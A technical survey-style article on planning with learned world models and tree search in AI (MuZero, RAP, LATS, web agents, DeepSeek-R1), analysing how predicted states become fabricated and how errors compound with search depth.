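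Search made the model stronger at chess. Its Elo rating was about 2,923 without search, 2,988 with 100 simulations and 3,209 with 2,000. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of about 64 percent. With 2,000 simulations, the model was roughly level with Stockfish at its second-highest setting and well below Stockfish at its highest. These ratings are approximate, partly because a search with 2,000 simulations took about twelve minutes, while Stockfish had two seconds. In Connect Four, 100 simulations added 244 Elo points. For the board game Hex, a game engine supplied the rules because the model had not been trained enough in tracking the board.

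Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs huge amounts of game data and a reliable engine to label it. Chess provides both, and its rules are the same in every game, but a household or a shopping site has no perfect labeller and no short, fixed list of rules.

They also trained a version of the model to search without an outside program managing the tree. The training examples were small search trees written out as text, up to three moves deep. The trained model wrote such a tree in a single output, with a few candidate moves, the replies to them, their values and a final choice. It played better when it wrote larger trees.

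### Searching over reasoning text

A search over reasoning text does not have to predict a world. In Tree of Thoughts, the best-known version, a node holds the question and the reasoning steps so far (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023, *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*). The language model proposes several next steps and rates the results, and the program can return to any earlier point by deleting the text after it.

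Appending a line to the text gives the next state exactly, but the line itself can be false. In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13. One solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Suppose the language model instead proposes "10 ÷ 4 = 2", which leaves 2, 9 and 13. These add up to 24, so the branch appears to succeed, and its only error is in the first line.

The search has to rely on the language model's own judgement unless a calculator or another outside check is available. RAP, whose tests on word problems come close to this design, uses two such judgements. It asks the model whether a step is correct and takes the probability of "Yes" as a reward. It also samples several answers to the same sub-question and rewards agreement between them. A mistake that the model makes consistently can earn a high reward from both.

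RAP's results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are more modest than in Blocksworld. With LLaMA-33B, chain of thought solved 29.4 percent of the problems, and RAP solved 48.6 percent with ten simulations. But a majority vote over ten ordinary chains of thought reached 46.8 percent, so most of the improvement did not require tree search. When RAP also combined the answers from its different paths, it reached 51.6 percent.

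On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, RAP gave the correct answer 94.2 percent of the time but a fully correct proof only 78.8 percent of the time. It therefore reached the right answer with a faulty proof on at least 15 percent of the puzzles.

### LATS: trying the actions for real

Zhou and colleagues' own system, Language Agent Tree Search or LATS, takes its observations from a real environment. The language model proposes several actions at a node, and the environment carries out each one and returns the result, such as a page from Wikipedia or the output of a program. Only then does the language model estimate the node's value:

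V(s) = λ · LM(s) + (1 − λ) · SC(s)

LM(s) is the model's score for the path so far, SC(s) measures how often the model proposed the same action when sampled repeatedly, and λ sets the balance between the two. The search follows the highest-scoring actions until the attempt ends, then backs up the final reward. After a failure, the language model writes a short account of what went wrong, which the program adds to later prompts.

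LATS outperformed simpler methods in several areas. With GPT-4, it solved 92.7 percent of HumanEval's programming problems, compared with 80.1 percent for GPT-4 alone. On these problems, LATS got its observations by running each solution against tests that the language model had written. On WebShop, a simulated online store, LATS raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 28 to 38 percent on 50 tasks.

On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require information from several Wikipedia articles, LATS answered 63 percent correctly, compared with 32 percent for an agent that used the same actions without search. In this test, the environment reported whether each submitted answer was correct. This feedback allowed a cleaner comparison between search methods, but a user with a real question could not provide it.

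A tree search that uses real observations still needs a good value estimate. When Zhou and colleagues removed the language model's score from that estimate, accuracy on HotPotQA fell from 63 to 37 percent.

LATS also needs to return to an earlier state and try a different action. This is easy after a Wikipedia search, because the program can restore the earlier text, but much harder after an action that submits an order or sends an email.

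### Web agents that predict the next page

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, and *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMA. Both systems respond to this problem by having a language model predict what a click would do. Neither uses MCTS, and in their main experiments both look only one step ahead. The agent proposes a few actions, predicts in a sentence or two how each would change the page, scores the predictions and carries out the best action. It then reads the real page and starts again.

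The table gives success rates for these systems with GPT-4o as the agent. The last column is for tree search that clicks through the site itself and backtracks by resetting it, which is possible only on test copies of websites.

| Test | No lookahead | Predicted pages | Tree search on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (WebDreamer) | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (WebDreamer) | 26.0% | 37.0% | not possible |
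| Mind2Web-Live (WebDreamer) | 20.2% | 25.0% | not possible |
| WebArena (WMA) | 12.8% | 16.6% | 19.2% |

WebDreamer was somewhat less accurate than real tree search but much faster. On VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, it took about three minutes per task, compared with about thirteen for tree search.

WebDreamer's advantage shrank when Gu and colleagues extended its predictions to two and three steps. The language model tended to generate useful-sounding next actions that the predicted page did not offer. As a result, the predicted outcomes of different first actions all looked fairly promising, and the scores no longer separated them well.

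Chae and colleagues gave four language models a web page and an action and asked them to pick the actual next page from two similar candidates. The models averaged 54.75 percent accuracy, barely better than guessing. Chae and colleagues then trained a smaller model on about 14,000 recorded transitions to describe only what changes on the page. On 200 tasks, the agent succeeded in 18 percent without predictions, in 17.5 percent with predictions from GPT-4o-mini without this training, and in 22 percent with predictions from the trained model. The first two results differ by one task, so GPT-4o-mini's predictions made essentially no difference.

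Chae and colleagues examined 50 of the trained model's wrong predictions and found that 42 percent included content that should not have been there, such as products the store did not sell. Another 26 percent were wrong about how parts of a page work, and 24 percent were true but too vague to be useful.

### Does the prediction do the work?

Gu et al. and Chae et al. both found that their agents performed worse without predictions, and they attributed the difference to the loss of the predicted states. But removing a prediction also removes a sentence or two of text about each action, and that text might help for other reasons. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) separated the two explanations by keeping the agent the same and replacing the predictions with placebos, as in a drug trial.

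The experiments used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a household where an agent does tasks such as putting a clean mug in the coffee machine. The first experiment covered 1,590 single decisions, each with four actions to choose from. One of the four was impossible, such as taking a mug from a counter that the agent had already left. A planning program with full information calculated the shortest plan after each action, so the correct choice was always known. A language model read a short note about each action and rated the action from 1 to 9. Only the note varied. The table shows how often three open models gave the top rating to a correct action.

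| Note about each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Filler text of the same length | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Predictions swapped between actions | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| The true next observation | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The models clearly used the notes, since they performed worse with swapped predictions and better with true observations. But their own predictions helped no more than filler did.

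Chen and Chen trace this mainly to predictions about whether an action will work. Llama-8B predicted success for 86 percent of the impossible actions. The two larger models did so for only about a quarter, but the impossible actions they identified were mostly ones they would have rated lowest anyway. With predictions from Qwen-27B, Llama-8B's accuracy rose by 5 points. A prediction can therefore help a single decision if it contains information that the model rating the actions lacks. This fits the WMA result, where a simulator trained on real transitions helped and one that was only prompted did not.

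The result was different in complete games. Chen and Chen ran the two larger models on 134 new games of up to 40 steps each. Qwen-27B won 81.3 percent of the games without notes and 90.3 percent with its own predictions, about as many as with true observations (88.8 percent). Yet most of its predictions about what it would find were wrong. When the agent followed a prediction that the object it needed was in an unvisited place, the object was there only 32 percent of the time, though this was still twice the rate for first visits without notes.

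To explain this, Chen and Chen tried a note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at the relevant place and contained no prediction. With this note, Qwen-27B won 87.3 percent of the games. They conclude that the predictions work largely as reminders. In a long game, the relevant observation may be many steps back, and the note puts it next to the action it concerns. The agent also returned less often to places it had already visited when it had its own predictions.

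The evidence for the reminder explanation is good but incomplete. Qwen-27B won only four more games with predictions than with reminders, too few to tell whether prediction added anything. For Gemma-31B, predictions raised the success rate by 6 points and reminders by only 1.5, so the explanation rests mostly on one model. The experiment also used only one environment, ALFWorld, which is fairly simple. But it shows that an agent can benefit from mostly false predictions, so better performance is weak evidence that a language model simulates its environment accurately.

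This matters more for tree search than for one-step lookahead. A web agent reads the real page after every action, so it never builds on its previous prediction, whereas RAP predicts each arrangement from the previous predicted one. A reminder may help an agent choose its next action, but it doesn't provide the prediction a search needs of the state two actions later.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on MCTS

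In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, a report on a language model trained to reason at length before answering. The report lists MCTS among the project's unsuccessful attempts. The researchers had tried to apply AlphaZero's training loop to reasoning text. They had the language model divide its answers into steps, searched over those steps using a value model, trained both models on the results and repeated the process.

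The researchers ran into two problems. The first was the number of choices at each step. A typical chess position has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. The researchers limited how far the search could expand each node, but then it tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The second was the value model, which guides every step of the search. They found it hard to train one that could judge unfinished reasoning accurately, and without such a model the loop did not keep improving the language model.

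This failure is narrower than people sometimes think. The report accepts that MCTS can improve a model's answers when a good value model already exists. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that the report also places the attempts early in the project.

The method that worked needs no value for unfinished reasoning. For each question, the model writes 16 complete answers, and simple rules check whether the final result is correct and the format is right. Training then compares each answer's reward *r* with those of the whole group:

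A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives about 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

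The company first trained a version called R1-Zero in this way, without showing it any human-written reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew much longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work, dropped lines of reasoning and tried alternatives. These long chains of reasoning did much of what the researchers had wanted the tree search to do. The model branches and backtracks within one continuous text, somewhat like DeepMind's chess model that writes out its own search, but R1-Zero had no example search trees to learn from.

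Any step in a long chain of reasoning can be false, just as in a tree of reasoning steps. R1-Zero's training rewarded correct final answers and formatting without checking the intermediate steps.

Tree search with language models has continued in more specialised roles. *DeepSearch* (2025) brings MCTS back into training, using the same general kind of reinforcement learning with checkable answers that produced R1. CASSANDRA (2026) writes its world model as a program and runs MCTS on it. Chen and Chen describe a growing group of systems for web and household agents, from 2025 and 2026, that train or refine a language model as a simulator and use it to look ahead.

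## What counts as a fabricated state

A fabricated state is a predicted state that the real environment would not reach from the same starting state by the same actions. For example, a language model may predict a shop page with products that the shop does not sell, or a Blocksworld arrangement in which the hand is both full and empty. If no sequence of actions could produce a fabricated state, it is also an impossible state. Researchers usually use the term "hallucination" instead, but not all in the same sense.

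### Four predictions on a small grid

Suppose an agent moves one cell at a time on a grid with five columns and three rows. A wall fills column 3 except for a gap at the top. A move into the wall or off the grid leaves the agent where it is.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | gap | | |
| Row 2 | | | wall | | |
| Row 1 | | agent | wall | | |

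The program queries the model for the result of moving the agent right. The correct prediction is that the agent stays in column 2, row 1. The table shows four possible predictions.

| Predicted position | Could the agent get there? | Verdict | What a checker has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 2, row 1 | Yes, by moving right | Correct | |
| Column 2, row 2 | Yes, but by moving up | Fabricated | The start, the action and the rules |
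| Column 4, row 1 | Not in one move, but in six | Fabricated | The start and the map |
| Column 3, row 1 | Never | Fabricated and impossible | The map |

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. The first is an unreachable state, which no single action could produce from the current state. The second is an incorrect action outcome, a state that some action would produce but the chosen one does not. On the grid, columns 3 and 4 are both unreachable in this sense, but column 4 is an ordinary cell that the agent could enter later through the gap, so "unreachable" is a broader term than "impossible".

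Incorrect action outcomes are the hardest to catch. A checker with a map can reject a state that puts the agent inside a wall, but to reject column 2, row 2, it has to know what moving right does, which the program was using the model to find out.

Over several steps, a state can be fabricated even though the last prediction looks fine. If the model moves the agent right twice, into the wall and out the other side, the agent ends up in column 4, while the real agent would still be in column 2. Errors can also cancel out. The model might wrongly move the agent up when the action was "right", then correctly move it back down to where the real agent would be after the same two actions. Only the first of these two predicted states is fabricated.

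When chance affects the outcome, several next states can be correct. A prediction of heads is not fabricated just because the coin came up tails, but a single state that merges heads and tails, like the one that misleads a deterministic model, is fabricated.

### Can a program detect them?

Alrasheed and colleagues also built a detector. Their world model predicts the image features that a fixed network computes from each frame. They added noise to the next state in real transitions and trained a second network to estimate how to remove it. The size of this second network's correction to a prediction shows how far the prediction is from the states that normally follow the current one.

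They tested the detector on two simulated navigation tasks, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. It scored 0.80 in a room with a wall and 0.69 in a maze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a simple statistical baseline. This detector does not use the action, so it cannot recognise a state that a different action would have produced. Another detector, which inferred the action from the two states and compared it with the one the agent had taken, scored 0.49 in the room with the wall. Alrasheed and colleagues explain that the world model also receives the action, so even its wrong predictions tend to look consistent with that action.

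These scores measure detection of fabricated states only indirectly. Alrasheed and colleagues could not observe which predictions were reachable, so they labelled the half with the larger errors as hallucinated. The test therefore shows that the detector can rank large errors above small ones, but not how often the predicted agent went through a wall. The same network can also shift a prediction towards a more likely state. This reduced the error by 6.4 percent in the room and 3.0 percent in the maze, but it cannot remove an error that leads to another valid state.

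### Errors of other kinds

A model error is a wrong prediction of what happens, and a fabricated state is one kind. A wrong reward is another, and it can occur even when the predicted state is correct. In a value error, the program predicts the right state but gives it the wrong value, for example by rating the cell beside the wall highly because the goal is close on the other side. In a search error, the model and the value estimates would have given a good plan a high score, but the search stopped before it found one.

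Blurred predictions are best compared with real states at the level of detail the planner uses. If a network predicts column 2.1, a planner that rounds to whole cells gets column 2, which is correct. A stricter standard would count nearly every neural network output as fabricated, since column 2.1 does not exist. Blur becomes fabrication when a model averages over different outcomes. If the agent ends up in column 2 half the time and in column 4 the other half, the average is column 3, which is inside the wall.

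Whether a false sentence creates a fabricated state depends on what the search uses as its state. Suppose a model writes "10 ÷ 4 = 2" in the Game of 24. If the state is the text so far, the false line is part of that text, and the state is not fabricated. If the state is the list of numbers left to play, the real list is 2.5, 9 and 13, so the list 2, 9 and 13 is fabricated. RAP's predicted block arrangements are states in this second sense, but a false remark in a chain of thought usually isn't.

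### Hidden states that depict nothing

MuZero's hidden states are the hardest case for the definition, because its training never compares them with real positions. Researchers can use a decoder to turn them into pictures, and decoders have produced impossible positions in the board game Gomoku, but the decoder may be at fault. A picture of a possible position is not conclusive either, because the decoder may have added something the hidden state lacks.

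Another approach is to compare the predicted hidden state with the one computed from the real next observation. This works for the models in *MEND*, which learn to predict the output of a fixed network. But in MuZero, the two states can differ even when the model is value equivalent. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that a compact model may improve a robot's success on long tasks even if it produces no interpretable image.

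A hidden state that follows an illegal move can be identified as fabricated without a decoder. If MuZero's search takes two counters from a pile of one, for example, the game has no next position for the resulting hidden state to represent. For hidden states that follow legal moves, "model error" is usually the safer term, because it requires only that the predicted reward, value or policy be wrong.

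### Missed grasps that become successes

Anyone can compare a video model's prediction with a recording. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for seven models in *WorldOracle*. They recorded 335 episodes in which robots or human hands picked up fruit, hung towels, poured water or pulled drawers. Each model generated a video of the result from the first image and the recorded actions. In the episodes that people controlled, about 40 percent of attempts failed, so a model could not do well by always predicting success.

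In one example, the real gripper misses the fruit, but the model's video shows a successful grasp. This is an incorrect action outcome. A fruit in a gripper is an ordinary sight, and a slightly different movement would have put it there, so the error can't be seen from the picture alone.

An automatic judge scored whether the predicted outcomes matched the real ones. On one robot, the AgiBot G2, the best of five models scored 72.5 out of 100 over the first 30 seconds and 60.3 over full episodes of about two minutes. The other four scored 51 to 56 over the first 30 seconds and 33 to 42 over full episodes. These averages cover every type of outcome, so they do not show how often a model predicted success when the real grasp missed.

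All the models tracked the arm better than the object it was handling. For example, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm's position and 45.4 for the object's. The recorded actions largely determine where the arm goes, but the object's movement depends on contact.

The training data for this robot contained fewer failures, around 20 percent, which might encourage a model to predict success. But Duan and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from their comparisons, because the models differ in architecture, earlier training and much else.

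### Is missing data the cause?

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that it is. They collected 427 hours of video, with actions and rewards, from 210 simulated tasks that range from robot manipulation to Atari games. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks. The model encodes an image as a compact code, predicts the next code from the action and decodes it into a new image. Hansen and Wang found three kinds of hallucination:

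- In perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder misrepresent the current image before the model predicts anything. An unfamiliar maze may come out with the agent and goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training data.
- In action-marginalized hallucination, the model largely ignores the action and produces a plausible future that would be much the same for any other action.
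- In scene-diverging hallucination, something physically implausible happens, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

A model that ignores the action predicts incorrect action outcomes, and the jumping ball is an unreachable state. Perceptual hallucination fits neither category because it corrupts the starting state. The root of the search tree would then be wrong, and even perfect predictions from it could lead to the wrong states.

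Hansen and Wang also propose three warning signals, none of which needs labelled errors. The first decodes a predicted code into an image, encodes the image again and measures how much the code has changed. The model builds each prediction in several small steps, and the second signal measures how much its estimate still changes in the later ones. The third generates several predictions from different random starting points and measures how much they disagree. Busy scenes raise all three signals, so they divide each one by the amount of movement in the scene. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal correlated at about −0.8 with the quality of the predicted video.

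Their best evidence about the cause comes from changing the data. In extra training, they weighted all tasks equally, whereas the original training had favoured tasks with more frames. This improved the predicted videos by 0.88 decibels on a standard measure of image similarity. Extra training alone does not explain the improvement. The encoder and decoder reconstructed images better only when their own extra training used the new weighting. The dynamics model's response to actions also improved when its own extra training used the new weighting, with only a very small gain otherwise.

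They then adapted the model to the ten tasks it had not been trained on, using 50 new trajectories per task. These trajectories were "real" in that they came from the simulator, not the model. The table compares several ways of collecting them. Video quality is measured relative to repeating the last frame, and the planning score runs from 0 to 1.

| Source of the new data | Video quality | Planning score |
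|---|---|---|
| No new data | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Taking no action | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Actions with a high warning signal | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |

All the new data greatly improved the videos, and the data collected using a warning signal brought planning to about 90 percent of its score with expert or human data. But planning scored lower with data from random actions than with no new data, even though the random data improved the videos by about 15 decibels. The planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded actions, so the random data may have harmed planning through that policy. The scores also come from only three episodes per task.

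Other results suggest that coverage is not the whole explanation. Hansen and Wang tested how well different measures identify the tasks on which the model ignores actions or predicts videos no better than repeating a single frame would. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure | Ignores actions | Video no better than a repeated frame |
|---|---|---|
| The three warning signals | 0.87–0.89 | 0.92–0.94 |
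| Movement in the scene | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance from other data | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of training frames | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The number of frames barely helps identify bad videos, but it is a crude measure of coverage because a million similar frames cover very little. Movement alone, however, identifies bad videos about as well as the warning signals do. This may be partly due to the test, because a repeated frame is hard to beat when little moves. The signals are divided by movement, so the same effect may also inflate their correlation with video quality.

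The encoder matters too. Hansen and Wang's encoder and decoder reconstructed familiar tasks at 38.3 decibels but new ones at only 17.3. Wan 2.1, an existing system trained on far more data, stayed at about 36.5 on both. This fits the coverage explanation, but Wan also has a different architecture. Hansen and Wang trained only one size of model, so a larger one might make fewer of these errors on the same data.

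Their experiments are good evidence that gaps in coverage cause many of these errors and that better-chosen data reduces them, but don't establish the stronger claim that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue".

### How false states corrupt real values

Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020), in *Hallucinating Value*, studied what happens when a program learns from states that do not exist. Their experiments used Dyna, a family of methods that learn values from real experience and from imagined steps. Dyna takes a state from memory, uses the model to predict where an action leads, and moves the stored value of that action towards

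r + γ · (highest stored value in the predicted next state)

where *r* is the predicted reward and *γ* the discount.

One example is Borderworld, a grid surrounded by border cells that the agent cannot enter. A network that has learned that "west" lowers the column number by one is likely to apply this beside the border too, and so predict a position inside the border. Suppose the stored value of moving west there is 0.3, the border cell still has its initial value of 1, the reward is 0 and *γ* is 0.9. The target is then 0.9, and an update that goes halfway raises the stored value to 0.6. The agent may now prefer walking into the border. Real attempts lower the value again, but more imagined steps raise it, and the agent can never visit the border cell to correct the value there.

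Jafferjee and colleagues proposed the hallucinated value hypothesis, that moving the values of real states towards those of simulated states impedes learning. To test it, they took a perfect model of Borderworld, added this one flaw and set the initial values to 1. Three versions of Dyna that updated real states towards simulated ones soon stopped improving. They had learned high values near the border, although the only reward was in the centre. Two other versions ran the model backwards from real states and updated only towards the values of real states, and both learned well.

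Jafferjee and colleagues designed this test to bring out the problem. The results were less uniform on three standard tasks, where the models were learned from data. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the three vulnerable versions did worse than ordinary Q-learning, which uses no model. In Cartpole, two of the three did better than Q-learning.

The hypothesis concerns Dyna-style learning, not tree search. Dyna stores the corrupted value and keeps using it, whereas MCTS computes averages to choose a move and then searches again. However, MuZero's Atari training uses value estimates from the search as targets, so if the search overrates fabricated states, the network could similarly learn the error. Jafferjee and colleagues did not test this.

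### When a false state changes a decision

Suppose the goal on the small grid is in the bottom right corner. The real route goes through the gap and takes seven moves, but if the model lets the agent pass through the wall, the search finds a route of three. The agent tries to move right, stays where it is, searches again from the same position and may well repeat this forever. If the goal is in the top left corner, the search can predict the same false state without harm, because the best route leads the other way.

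Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured this difference on a larger grid, where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe the state, six matter for the task, such as the agent's position and whether it has the key, and six describe distractions, such as a wandering object. Wang and colleagues added random noise to the predictions of a perfect model and planned with a tree that covered every sequence of four actions.

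Two of the noisy models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The agent succeeded 97 percent of the time when all the noise was on the distractions, as often as with the perfect model, but 37 percent of the time when the noise was mainly on the numbers that matter. Errors in the agent's position did harm only when they were large enough to put it in the wrong cell after rounding.

Which errors matter depends on the task. One distraction, a colour, had no effect in the first task but showed which of two goals was safe in a second. Noise on the colour then reduced success from 97 to 82 percent, while similar noise on another distraction remained harmless.

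A single rare event can also decide the outcome. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 12,000 random moves, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. The network's average errors were small, but when the agent reached the key, it predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", below the 0.5 needed to open the door. The predicted state, with the agent on the key's cell and its hands empty, looks unremarkable, but it made every imagined route through the door fail, and the agent never reached the goal.

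Measuring only the relevant errors does not solve the problem for learned models. Of seven trained networks, the one with the smallest relevant error succeeded only 4 percent of the time, because its predictions drifted from its training data over several steps. Wang and colleagues also gave their planner exact values for every state, which a planner outside a small test grid would not have.

Even a relevant error changes the decision only if it changes which action looks best. WorldModelGym, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, scores the choice of action separately from the accuracy of the predicted reward. In one test, five sequences of actions earn a simulated robot total rewards of 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33. A model that predicted 400 for the first and 300 for each of the others would be wrong about all five and still choose the best, whereas one that predicted the first four exactly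 but gave the last 700 would choose the worst.

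## Why a growing tree leaves the training data

The case that a larger search produces more fabricated states rests on three premises:

1. As a tree grows, it tries actions that the policy behind the training data rarely or never took.
2. The model predicts the results of those actions less accurately.
3. Each prediction builds on the one before it, so errors accumulate with depth.

There is good evidence for all three, but also a serious objection to each.

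### Actions the data rarely contains

Suppose every state offers ten actions and the training data covers two of them. The data then covers 2 of the 10 possible paths one step from the root, 4 of 100 after two steps, and 8 of 1,000 after three. If a program expanded the whole tree to depth three, more than 99 percent of its deepest nodes would depend on at least one action that the data doesn't cover.

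But MCTS doesn't expand the whole tree, and the policy prior steers it towards familiar actions. Suppose the two covered actions have priors of 0.45 each and the other eight have 0.0125 each. If the search divided its visits in proportion to the prior, 90 percent would go to covered actions at each step, and about 73 percent of its three-step paths would stay within the data, compared with 0.8 percent in the full tree.

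This protection weakens as the search gets longer, because the exploration bonus of an untried action keeps growing. If *c* is 1.25 and untried actions start with an average value of 0, the search first tries one of the eight uncovered actions after roughly 1,200 visits to a node where the covered actions average 0.5. If the covered actions average 0.25, it does so after roughly 400 visits. The search therefore leaves the training data soonest where the covered actions have low average values, as in a losing position.

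MuZero learns from its own games, so if its search overrates an unusual move, it will probably play that move, and the real result enters the training data. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) describes the same kind of correction in other agents that collect their own data. These agents gather data where the model predicts high rewards, which is where their policy tends to go, so they rarely meet an unfamiliar state during evaluation. A program that learns from a fixed set of recordings doesn't get this correction.

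Even data that covers every action in every state may not be enough. In *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang (2024) constructs a game of H moves, each left or right, in which only the last move affects the reward. Left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0. A wrong model predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts 100 for going right every time. If training only compares predicted rewards with recorded ones, it can't distinguish this model from the true one until the data includes a game with only right moves. With random play and H = 20, this happens about once in a million games, although about half of the recorded moves go right. A planner using the wrong model would go right 20 times for a predicted reward of 100 and receive 0. Jiang's example simplifies MuZero, which also trains on values and policies, but the same kind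 of failure can occur in any tree that can combine familiar steps into a sequence nobody has recorded.

### How well MuZero's model handles unfamiliar actions

Hansen and Wang's video experiments linked gaps in coverage to prediction errors but did not involve tree search. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested MuZero in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright; 30 on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land safely; and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, the setting MuZero was designed for. The researchers saved each agent's network at several points during training.

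Model error was measured by choosing a sequence of actions from a real state and comparing the discounted sum of rewards from the environment with the sum the model predicted for the same actions. The comparison did not include the value estimate.

The first test used the policy that had collected the training data. The models were very accurate over short sequences, but their error grew steadily with sequence length, even within the five or ten steps for which they had been unrolled in training. They were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the agents' own behavior.

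He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error, in all three games and throughout training. The pattern became clearer as training went on, possibly because the agents' behavior became more predictable.

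No sensible player would try many of these sequences, so He and colleagues also tested whether a model from one point in training could evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate on the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. This is a serious limitation, because if the model gives a better policy a low value, searching longer will not help to find it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the policies' rewards hardly differ over five steps. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger in all three games, and the mismatch between models and policies from different points in training was more pronounced.

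Finally, they measured how these errors affect planning. They ran MCTS with the learned model and with the true rules, each with MuZero's prior and with a uniform prior over actions. They replaced the value estimates with random playouts inside the model to isolate the model's contribution.

| Game | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, MuZero's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some extent, but far worse than with the true rules | Better than the prior without search |
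| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the prior without search |
| Breakout | Fails completely | No better than the prior without search |

Even in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, search with the learned model improved on the prior much less than search with the true rules did.

The prior limits the damage because it learns from the same searches that determine the agent's actions. It therefore favors actions that are common in the training data, where the model is most accurate. He and colleagues found that, in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, the simulated paths had smaller errors with MuZero's prior than with a uniform one. The prior mainly saves time in AlphaZero, but in MuZero it also keeps the search away from areas where the model is inaccurate, although its influence fades in a long search.

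Ordinary use is probably less dangerous than the complete failures suggest. The playouts consisted of random actions, which the model predicts poorly, and in Lunar Lander they could run to a depth of 128 steps, although training had unrolled the model for only ten. MuZero normally stops at the new node and uses its value estimate instead. In Breakout, removing the prior hurt search with the true rules at least as much as search with the learned model, so part of that failure may be search error. He et al. also caution that their results may not apply to models with additional training losses, such as EfficientZero's consistency loss. The link between unlikely actions and larger errors is better supported.

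*When to Trust Your Model* (2019) reports that more training data made a learned model more accurate on the policy that collected the data, and also made its error rise less as the policy changed. The model learned from states that one policy visited, and its error was then measured on each new version as that policy improved. This experiment tested gradual changes, however, and a tree search can jump straight to an action that the old policy never took.

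### How errors add up along a path

Suppose a model gets each prediction right 98 percent of the time, and that errors are independent and never corrected. Then about 90 percent of five-step paths contain no error (0.98⁵), but only 67 percent of twenty-step paths do (0.98²⁰). If accuracy drops to 80 percent outside the training data, only about a third of five-step paths are free of error (0.8⁵).

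In practice, one error makes another more likely, because a fabricated state is an unusual input for the next prediction. If 98 percent is the average accuracy over all steps, this clustering leaves more paths without any error than independent errors would, but the remaining paths contain more errors each. Errors can also cancel out.

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, gives a limit on how much such errors can distort a value. If the model is nearly right about every state and action, then any policy earns nearly as much in the model as in the real environment. The possible gap grows with the number of future steps that count. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, write it as

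|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V(s) is the real value of state *s* under some policy, and V̂(s) is its value in the model under the same policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, *γ* is the discount, and ε_R is the largest error in a predicted reward. The error in the predicted next-state probabilities is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states, and ε_T is the largest such error. 1/(1 − *γ*) is roughly the number of future steps whose rewards matter much to the value, and it is also the highest value a state can have.

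If the model puts 2 percent of the probability on wrong states, ε_T is 0.04, because it counts both that 2 percent and the 2 percent missing from the right states. The table assumes perfect reward predictions.

| Discount γ | Highest possible value | Limit from the original lemma | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 66 |

With a discount of 0.99, the original limit is useless, since no value error can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr found the reason in the usual proof, which lets the model misplace another 2 percent of the probability at every step. After 50 steps, this adds up to more probability than there is. They instead track how much of the probability the model still has in the right place. After *t* steps, this is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which here is 0.98ᵗ, the same expression as in the calculation for error-free paths. Their limit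 is

1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

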